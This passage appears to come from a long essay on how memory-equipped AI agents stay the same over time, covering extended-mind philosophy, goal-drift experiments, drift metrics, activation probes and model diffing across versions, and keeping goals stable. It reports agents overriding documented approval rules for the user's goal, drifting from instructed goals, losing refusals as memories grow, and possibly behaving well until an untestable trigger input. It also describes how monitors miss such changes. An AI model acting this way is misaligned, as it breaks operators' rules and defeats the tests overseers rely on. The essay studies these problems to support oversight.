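If the rule lasts only in a file, does the agent remember it? The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too.

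Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga. They reject the alternative description, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's trip by saying she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it, and they see no more need for that step in Otto's case.

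"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without checking. Not every book on a shelf meets these conditions. The paper also suggests, less firmly, that Otto must have accepted the information earlier and written it down for that reason.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses using something with having it as a part. A woman doing long division may need a pencil to finish, but the pencil is not part of her thinking. They add that thoughts have meaning of their own, unlike marks on paper, which have only the meaning people give them.

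The objection is plausible for Otto because his brain and his notebook work so differently. The contrast is weaker for a language model, because once the scaffold loads the notes, the model processes them the same way as words it wrote a minute ago. If being text makes the notes merely a tool, then most of what an agent keeps from earlier in the same conversation is also merely a tool.

By Clark and Chalmers's standards, only some memory files count as part of an agent's mind. A short file that the scaffold loads in full at every session is always available, and models tend to rely on such files. An archive of 10,000 old notes from which the scaffold fetches three is more like a library, since the agent doesn't see most of it. If a stranger adds a line to the file, the agent may trust it as much as the rest, but the line fails the condition that the agent must have accepted it in the past.

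All of these are part of the agent's state, just as the notes file was part of the database assistant's. That includes the stranger's line and the forgotten archive, so being part of the state isn't enough to make something a memory. The agent also relies on its file for more than Otto gets from his notebook. Otto looks up an address, but he already wants to see the exhibition, while the agent may learn only from its file that it is translating a manual.

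### The Narrative Continuity Test

Stefano Natangelo, a physician, takes a stricter view. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, calls today's memory features "retrieval, not retention", because they paste stored notes into a prompt and leave the model itself as it was. He asks whether a system remains the same interlocutor over time, and lists five things it would need:

- It keeps important facts, knows when it learned them, and uses them when they matter.
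- It holds on to its goals until it completes or openly revises them.
- It notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
- Its opinions and manner of speaking stay stable unless it has a reason to change them.
- It keeps to its role and to the limits of that role.

A system has to satisfy all five together. In one example, the stored notes record that a user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. When she reports symptoms of a bladder infection, the model suggests aspirin. She objects that she can't take it because of her favism, and the model suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries the same kind of warning. Natangelo calls this a failure of self-correction because the model didn't mention the risk or apply her correction to the next drug.

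Natangelo claims that larger models and longer contexts can't fix such failures, because the architecture lacks a persistent state. But he mostly lists things a system has to do, such as bringing up an allergy without a reminder. A scaffold that always loads a list of allergies could do that with an ordinary language model. Natangelo can fairly answer that somebody has to decide what goes on the list. However, he sets no thresholds and gives no procedure for running the test, so he can't show that every such repair must fail.

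The favism example also shows that an agent can have a fact in its notes, and even in the conversation, and still fail to act on it in its next decision.

### Reciting a rule and acting without it

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give this problem a precise form. They break an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, role, goal and constraints, and connect each one to something checkable in the scaffold, such as a line of text in the context. An ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect what the model does next. They then take a window of several steps and distinguish two conditions:

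- Occurrence: for every ingredient, there is some step in the window at which it is active.
- Co-instantiation: there is some single step in the window at which every ingredient is active.

The translating agent could meet the first condition but fail the second if its scaffold fetched only the stored note that best matches the latest message.

| Step | Latest message | Goal in context | Approval rule in context |
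|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The editor asks what the agent is working on | Yes | No |
| 2 | The editor asks whether chapters may go to the printer yet | No | Yes |
| 3 | The software tells the agent to finish the next item | Yes | No |

The agent describes its job correctly at step 1 and recites the rule at step 2. At step 3, it reads that chapter 12 is complete and due at the printer, and sends it. Testing only the first two steps would not have revealed this failure.

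Perrier and Bennett define a weak score, the share of windows with occurrence, and a strong score, the share with co-instantiation. The strong score can never exceed the weak one, because ingredients that are all active at one step are each active somewhere in the window. But the weak score can be 1 while the strong score is 0. This happens if one ingredient is active only at even steps and another only at odd steps, because every window of two or more steps then has occurrence and none has co-instantiation.

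They also prove that adding retrieval can lower the strong score. For example, if an agent's context contains a compact block of text stating its whole identity at every step, long retrieved documents could push part of that block out. If an architecture can never hold all the ingredients at once, the strong score is zero whatever the agent does. A corrective prompt can restore only the ingredients it can reach, so if an agent has lost four and the prompt can reach one, the agent recovers at most a quarter of what it lost.

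These results are about an abstract model, and the paper includes no measurements of real agents. Some of the limits may rarely matter now that several models can read a million tokens at once.

The strong score also doesn't quite measure what an overseer needs, because it counts a window as passing if everything is active at any one step, which may not be the step where the agent acts. If the scaffold had fetched both notes at step 2, the window in the table would have met the strong condition, and the agent would still have sent the chapter at step 3. It would be better to check each step where the agent can do something consequential. When the window is a single step, the two conditions are the same.

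Even an agent with everything in view may not comply. Perrier and Bennett say in their published abstract that joint activation is necessary but not sufficient, and recent experiments support the claim that it is not sufficient. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents in simulated workplaces broke documented rules, and in 98.3% of 1,016 violations the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often cited the user's goal to justify overriding the rule. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging medical care for patients also often broke consent rules they had read.

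Software can enforce a rule more reliably than a reminder can. *MetaAct* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated online shop broke a rule at a rate of 0.390 when the rule was in their prompt and 0.400 when it wasn't. When the software blocked the forbidden actions, the rate fell to 0.010. For the translating agent, the publisher could make the printing tool reject any chapter the editor hasn't approved. The rule would then hold at every step without the model having to represent it.

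### Goal drift when the goal stays in view

An agent can also drift from its goal while the instruction stays in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

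The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent put into suitable stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. An agent that put in 80% without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. Over 30 trading quarters with a plainly worded profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With an emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other.

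In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Under the hardest conditions, though, it was slightly slow to sell its old holdings. Most models were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

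Arike and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. An agent that has followed its goal from the start has a record of actions consistent with that goal, but after a long period of pursuing profit, its context contains dozens of examples that conflict with it. To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agents' past replies with gibberish, drift rose with the number of examples.

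The gibberish test is only suggestive. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and copying nonsense isn't much like deciding to favour profit, since an agent that starts doing it can't use its tools and gets the worst possible score. But the general explanation fits an agent that works out its goal from its conditions, because its own past behaviour is one of those conditions.

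In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stricter prompt, none of them drifted noticeably over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave the models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them carry on for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in their instructions.

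In another test, each model continued from its own history. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the team rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

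Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent no longer follows its current instructions. One could equally call it persistence, since the agent kept pursuing its original goal after someone silently removed that goal from its prompt. The record of its actions still contained the old goal. The same behaviour would look like loyalty if the original goal were good and someone had tampered with the prompt.

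The results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to rank patients by insurance, most models recovered well after inheriting a drifted record. Each test had only five or ten runs per model, and stronger models have come out since. Some long runs also fail for reasons that have little to do with memory. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), agents running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes fell into loops and rarely recovered, and these failures showed no clear link to how full the context was.

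### Must an agent keep to yesterday's plan?

If the translating agent finds its own plan in the notes, does it have any reason to follow the plan beyond the reasons it can see today? Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what it is rational for someone to believe or do at a given moment depends only on her mental states at that moment. Her past beliefs and intentions matter only through what she now remembers or has evidence of, and she should treat them much as she would treat another person's. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), Sarah Moss defends the related view that any facts about what is rational over time derive from more fundamental facts about what is rational at a moment.

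Hedden argues partly from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. If rationality required people to stay consistent with their own past beliefs, what the copy should believe would depend on whether it is the same person as the woman. Hedden finds that implausible, since the copy has the same evidence either way. Such cases are routine for language models, because servers can rebuild and copy conversations. On Hedden's view, nobody has to count the instances before asking what the agent should do next.

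Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) takes the opposite approach. It treats an intention as a commitment that settles a question, so that a person can build further plans on it without deciding again. People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. They should therefore be reluctant to reconsider a plan, though new information can justify doing so. If the translating agent decides to do the hydraulics chapters first and the editor books a hydraulics expert for Tuesday, it would be foolish for the agent to reconsider the order every morning.

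Hedden can accept most of this example. The expert's booking is in the notes, so the agent has a reason today to stick to the plan. His view differs from Bratman's when today's reasons are evenly balanced or weigh slightly against the plan. Suppose the agent finds a note that it chose *casquillo*, but no chapter has used the word yet and it now leans slightly towards *buje*. On Hedden's view, the note is evidence that an equally competent translator preferred *casquillo*, and the agent should weigh it and choose. Bratman's view is that the agent should not reconsider the choice unless something new has come up.

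The time-slice view describes the agent's position well. The agent has only its present context and can't tell by introspection whether it wrote its notes or somebody forged them, so treating them as testimony is sensible. Menon and colleagues' test also shows that deferring to the past can be a mistake. When the prompt was silently rewritten, some models followed their old conduct against their current instructions.

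But an agent that reconsiders everything at every step will be unstable, even if each decision is reasonable. The 36% chance of consistent terminology came from this kind of repeated fresh choice. Constant reconsideration would also give anyone who wanted to talk the agent out of its plan a new chance at every step. Bratman's advice is therefore good design even for a system that fits Hedden's description. The agent can be instructed to follow recorded decisions by default, and it can record who made each decision, why, and what would justify reopening it.

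Unlike the agent's own plan, the editor's rule binds the agent because the editor imposed it and has not withdrawn it. On both views, an agent that knows the rule should follow it. If a summary omits the rule, the time-slice view implies that the agent may send the chapter without being irrational, since nothing in its present state counts against doing so. That may be fair to the agent, but the printer still receives a chapter the editor has not approved. The mistake occurs in the steps between the session in which the agent received the rule and the session in which it acted, so someone has to design the whole sequence to prevent it.

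## How can an agent be compared with itself at a later time?

If an agent forms its goals anew on each occasion, a record of its activations on Monday is a poor guide to its state on Thursday, when different text will produce different activations. An overseer can instead put the agent in the same conditions on both days and compare what it does.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and an overseer wants to know whether it still refuses fraudulent ones. She writes three kinds of fraudulent request and runs each many times on a test copy of the system.

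| Who seems to be asking | Refusals on Monday | Refusals on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown supplier | 98% | 100% |
| A known supplier with new bank details | 98% | 100% |
| The finance director, who wants a large transfer at once | 98% | 94% |
| **Average** | **98%** | **98%** |

The averages match, but the agent now pays the fake director three times as often as before, in 6% of runs instead of 2%. The following measure keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling out:

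*D* = Σ *w*(*c*) · *d*(π₁(·|*c*), π₂(·|*c*))

Here *c* is a condition, such as the request from the fake director. π₁(·|*c*) is the set of probabilities for the agent's possible responses to that condition on the first occasion, and π₂(·|*c*) is the same for the later occasion. The function *d* measures how far apart the two sets are and is zero if they are identical. The weight *w*(*c*) is the importance the overseer gives the condition, and the weights add up to one.

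When the agent can only pay or refuse, a simple choice for *d* is the absolute difference between the two refusal rates. The differences are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so with equal weights *D* is about 0.027.

### The weights decide the verdict

Suppose that out of every 1,000 fraudulent requests, 700 come from unknown suppliers, 290 from known suppliers and 10 from fake directors. On Monday the agent would pay 20 of the 1,000. On Thursday it would pay fewer than one, so by this count it has become much safer.

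If a wrongly paid supplier costs the company $100 and a fake director costs it $100,000, the expected loss per 1,000 requests rises from about $22,000 on Monday to $60,000 on Thursday. The two calculations use the same refusal rates and differ only in their weights.

The overseer cannot use *D* to decide which calculation to use. *D* also has no sign, so an improvement can raise it as much as a deterioration. If she weights the requests by how often they occur, *D* is 0.02, and nearly all of that comes from the agent's better handling of suppliers. She can use *D* to detect that something has changed, but she has to look at the separate conditions to see whether the change is for the worse.

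The choice of *d* matters too. A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on ratios of probabilities. The divergence from Monday to Thursday is infinite for both kinds of supplier, because the agent sometimes paid them on Monday and never does on Thursday. For the fake director it is only about 0.02, so this measure would rank two harmless improvements above the dangerous lapse.

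Chance also produces differences. With 100 runs of each request, the overseer would see about two payments to the fake director on Monday and six on Thursday, which could easily be luck. Even an unchanged agent would get a *D* of about 0.015 from that many runs. With 1,000 runs, the counts would be about 20 and 60, and luck would be a poor explanation. She should also test Monday's agent against itself to learn how large *D* is when nothing has changed.

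Any condition she did not think of has a weight of zero. If she did not think of fraudsters who write in Portuguese, *D* will not show whether the agent has started paying them.

### What has to stay the same

"The same conditions" can mean two things for an agent with stored notes, depending on whether the notes count as part of the conditions. If they do, the overseer has to give the agent Monday's notes again on Thursday. If the weights and software haven't changed, *D* will then be zero apart from chance, whatever the agent has written since Monday. This comparison tests only the model and the software around it.

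To test the whole agent, she has to repeat Monday's requests but let the agent use Thursday's notes. If this comparison shows a difference and the one with Monday's notes doesn't, the change in the notes caused it.

An agent is easier to compare with its earlier self than a person is, because the overseer can keep a copy of Monday's agent. If she thinks of a fourth kind of fraud on Friday, she can test both the copy and the current agent on it.

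An agent can be compared directly with its earlier version only if someone has kept that version. Companies that rent a model from a provider often can't keep the old version, and they may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a system that queried 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for over four months. It compared the probabilities they gave for a single token and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The results suggested that undisclosed changes are widespread among both open and closed models.

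Such monitoring can detect a change without showing whether it is important. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which several next tokens are almost tied. Even small changes in the model can reverse the order of these tokens, but an overseer can learn almost nothing from a reversal about whether the agent still refuses fraudulent invoices.

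*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the problem as deciding whether the model's parameters are the same at two times. It also lists changes to the system prompt among the possible causes of a change, though these don't alter the parameters. A user who sees only the replies can't always tell whether the prompt or the parameters changed, and for most purposes she needs to know about both kinds of change.

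### Using the same probe on two versions

An overseer with access to the activations could train a probe on Monday's model to detect fraudulent requests, then apply the same probe to Thursday's model. But the probe can fail even if the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Suppose the model represents how suspicious a request is with two numbers, and the fake director's request gives (3, 1). The next layer multiplies these by its own weights, (2, 1), and gets 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Now rotate both pairs by a quarter turn, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The layer gets (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2, which is still 7, so nothing downstream changes and the model's function stays the same. But the encoding has changed, so a probe that reads suspicion from the first number would read 3 before the rotation and −1 after it.

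The same is possible for whole transformers. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that engineers can rotate the activations passing between the components of a common kind of transformer without changing its output, if they adjust the weights to match. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that this works because the layers rescale each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also proves that the rotated and original models give the same output for every input, so testing their behaviour would reveal no difference.

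Engineers make these rotations deliberately, but it is less clear how far ordinary training has a similar effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation, and that the same holds for successive versions within one training run. Its evidence comes from small models.

Tsatsos (2026) studied larger models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, training probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both the safe and the harmful training prompts used alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" was labeled safe and "How can I kill a person?" was labeled harmful. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models built from the same base, one a chat model and the other trained on a stronger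 model's written reasoning.

The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured how often a probe scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one; guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and these scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the later models.

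A probe measures movement along only one direction, so it doesn't detect rotation into other directions. If rotation relative to the probe's direction were the only change, a 30-degree turn would preserve 87% of the probe's separation between safe and unsafe prompts. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the angle was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked.

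But although the scores mostly kept their order, their level shifted. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes raised false alarms for 29% to 42% of prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the models trained on reasoning. An overseer would therefore need to reset the threshold for each version. Otherwise, a rise in alarms might lead her to conclude that her users had become more dangerous when only the model had changed.

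Some probes become less accurate when the model is updated. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes from earlier stages of training to predict later versions' performance on tasks. One type still scored about 0.75 on the final version, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. A possible remedy is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts, because rotating all the activations together doesn't change those similarities. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes that used shared reference texts were more robust to fine-tuning than standard ones.

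### When the probe still works but the behaviour has changed

A probe can also miss a change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models with versions that had been trained further. One task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several of the base models gave answers that did not reflect it. The further training fixed this, yet someone who checked only the probes would have seen no improvement.

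In another task, the models had to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers did not, and the later training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock swapped internal states between versions and found that, from the middle layers onward, the change was at the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and forms its answer. An overseer trying to detect such a change should probe those tokens as well as the text.

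Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data. The model became better at recognising AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but its answers on chat messages became the opposite of the correct ones. A comparison based only on newspapers would have shown an improvement.

### Searching for whatever has changed

An overseer can use a probe to look for something she already has in mind, or model diffing to look for any difference between two models' internals. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a common tool for model diffing, the crosscoder. Researchers run both models on the same text and train one dictionary of concepts on the combined activations. Each entry has a separate direction for each model, so the two models can represent the same concept differently. If an entry has almost no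 strength in the older model, the newer model may have acquired that concept.

A concept that the crosscoder lists as new may be an old one in a new form. Suppose the older model represents an urgent payment by activating "payment" and "urgent" together, while the newer one has a single pattern for both. The crosscoder might list "urgent payment" as new, although both models could represent it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* warns of such errors. Small changes can also be hard to find, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) develops a version of the method for models that received only narrow extra training.

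Crosscoders can even compare models with different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, using a crosscoder trained on 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. To check that the crosscoder had matched the models' concepts, the researchers took a pattern that makes one model flatter its users and translated it into the other model's internal representation. The pattern made both models sycophantic in similar ways.

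This weakens the claim that nobody can compare an agent with its later self by comparing states. The best case for that claim was the imagined assistant whose weights never stop changing. If a crosscoder can match concepts between separately trained models, it could presumably match them between two versions of the same assistant. But it needs both versions' activations on the same texts. If nobody recorded the Monday version's activations or saved its weights, researchers can compare only behaviour, much as with the mice whose neurons changed roles.

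### Five scores for an agent's identity

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes behavioural tests for comparing an agent with itself. Each test produces a score from zero to one.

- Identifiability: start the agent many times from the same prompt and count how often its description of itself matches the expected one.
- Continuity: tell the agent something, such as that its ID is 2934, and ask about it several steps later.
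- Consistency: ask the same question in different words and count how many pairs of answers agree.
- Persistence: ask the agent in successive sessions who it is and what it is trying to do, and measure how similar the answers are.
- Recovery: disturb the agent, correct it, and measure how much of the way back it comes.

The persistence score illustrates how much the result of a comparison depends on the formula. For each pair of successive sessions, the distance between the two answers is divided by the largest distance between any two sessions, and the result is subtracted from one. The score is the average of these values.

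An agent that alternates between "I pay invoices" and "My job is paying invoices" over ten sessions would have a persistence of about zero, because every step between consecutive sessions is as large as the largest distance between any two. An agent that says "I pay invoices" for five sessions and "I trade shares" for the next five would score 0.89 despite changing jobs, because eight of its nine steps have a distance of zero. Comparing each session with the first one, on a scale fixed in advance, would be better.

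Perrier and Bennett ran the tests in five experiments on agents built from GPT-4o mini. Every score in their main table is either 0 or 1, so small failures are hard to tell from large ones. Identifiability was 0 in all five, but they say this doesn't mean the agents had no identity, and that a less strict matching rule might give a different result. In one experiment, agents had perfect persistence with and without a memory retrieval system, but those with the system made worse plans, so an agent's description of itself can stay the same while the quality of its work changes.

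They also acknowledge that their distance measures can miss contradictions. "I pay only with approval" and "I pay even without approval" share most of their words but would lead to very different payments.

### Layers that change at different speeds

How often an overseer should repeat a comparison depends on which part of the agent can change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities, and later training gives it its usual manners and refusals. Above these are the file in which the agent describes itself, its stored memories, and any updates to its weights while it is in use. Tallam gives each layer four ratings between zero and one, and combines them into a score for how hard the layer is to oversee:

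load = speed × effect × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

| Layer | Speed of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight updates in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

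The self-description changes fastest but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and change it back. Memory is harder to oversee, since an overseer can read every note without knowing how strongly it will affect the next decision. Tallam chose the ratings for illustration and did not measure them. They also depend on the system. Most agents in use today never update their own weights, so the speed and load of that last layer are both zero, and memory is the main concern.

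Tallam also tested whether restoring the visible layer restores the behaviour. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description containing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one containing instructions to be decisive, and let the agent collect memories of users who praised speed. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers to five business problems were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

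The original agent scored 2.0 and the edited one scored 7.0, a shift of 5.0 points. With its careful description restored, the agent scored 5.4, so 3.4 points of the shift, or 68%, remained.

Tallam reads this as drift that survived a correction in the visible layer. But in the stored requests, users had asked for speed, with phrases such as "lead with what to do". The experiment did not include an agent that kept its careful description throughout, and such an agent might have become just as decisive after the same requests. The remaining 68% may therefore come from the agent following its users' stated wishes, which someone could reasonably want. The result does support the more modest claim that reading an agent's self-description is a poor way to check whether it has gone back to how it was.

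### Can an agent become unsafe after passing its tests?

Developers usually test an agent before it has collected many memories, so it could pass every test and become misaligned afterwards without anyone retraining it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports such a comparison for a programming agent built on a large Qwen model. After the agent stored strategies from its earlier work and received them again in its context, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another run, the agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning.

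The memories don't have to contain anything harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such agents save episodes that received good feedback and later retrieve the ones that resemble a new request. Suppose customers praised the invoice agent whenever it paid quickly. A demand from the fake director resembles those episodes more than it resembles a policy document about fraud, so the agent may retrieve a dozen examples of quick payment and no reminder to check.

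Old tests may also become unreliable because new ideas can change what an agent's existing rules lead it to do. Suppose its instructions forbid payments without approval, and for months it accepts only a signed form as approval. Then it learns from contract law that a clause someone signed years ago can count as approval in advance. The wording of the instruction hasn't changed, but the agent now reads it as allowing payments it would have refused before. The overseer's account of the agent was correct until then, and she may not notice that it no longer is, because none of her tests involved contracts.

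This problem gets worse as an agent learns things its overseers don't understand, since one new idea can change the effects of many old ones. People can sometimes predict an outcome without following the reasoning if they know the aim. Someone who can't understand a chess grandmaster's ideas can still expect her to win, because they know she is trying to. An agent's overseers are unsure of its aims, so they can't rely on this kind of prediction.

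### Preserving a goal by copying it

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that it would be feasible to keep the goals of advanced digital systems steady for extremely long periods. It considers AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, in an institution willing to spend heavily on stability. It leaves open whether anyone would or should do this.

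The first example is data storage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies far apart makes it less likely that one fire or earthquake will destroy them all.

A written goal may still be unclear in a situation its writers never imagined. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole digital mind that understands the goal, and starting a fresh copy whenever a hard case arises.

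They accept that copying solves only part of the problem. Error correction protects data from accidental damage, but a system can also change by correctly processing what it learns. They say it is unclear what will happen to a system's goal if the concepts it uses to understand that goal shift. The agent that learned contract law has this problem, and perfect copies of its instructions would not prevent it.

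One proposal is for an institution to control which of its AI systems learn, and for how long. It could often reset them to a version it has tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree. Where a task needs long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one. If some argument reliably made the copies disagree, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or even stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

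Today's agents are easy to reset because each session already begins with the same weights. The company could start the invoice agent with its original notes and ask whether it would approve a payment that the experienced agent wants to make. But the fresh copy needs enough background to judge the case, and that background might be what changed the experienced agent's mind. The fresh copy may refuse a legitimate payment if it isn't shown the contract, but may reason its way to the same loophole if it is. Briefing several copies differently would show whether the verdict depends on the briefing, but not which verdict is right.

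### What a passed test supports

Suppose the invoice agent refuses every fraudulent request in a large test on Monday. If growing memories are the main danger, this result is good evidence of how the agent behaves with Monday's notes, but it becomes weaker evidence as the notes grow. The overseer should repeat the test with the agent's current notes, both on a schedule and after notable events, because one agent's safety collapsed suddenly. She could also add a year's worth of plausible notes to a copy of the agent and test it before the real agent accumulates that many.

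If new ideas are the main danger, repeating the old test helps less. The agent could still refuse every request on the list while its new understanding of approval opened a loophole that nobody thought to test. Passing the test then supports a prediction only while the agent understands the relevant concepts as it did on Monday. Model diffing might reveal a new concept if the weights have changed. But if the concept came from the notes, the weights would be the same, and the overseer would have to find it in the notes or in the activations they produce.

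Finnveden and colleagues argue that a test pass can keep its value indefinitely, because it belongs to a saved version that the company can restore at any time. But the pass covers only the kinds of input that the testers could create. An agent might recognise some inputs that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. It could behave well until it received one of these, and then misbehave. They suggest supervising the agent whenever such an input appears, and examining its internal computations for signs of this plan.
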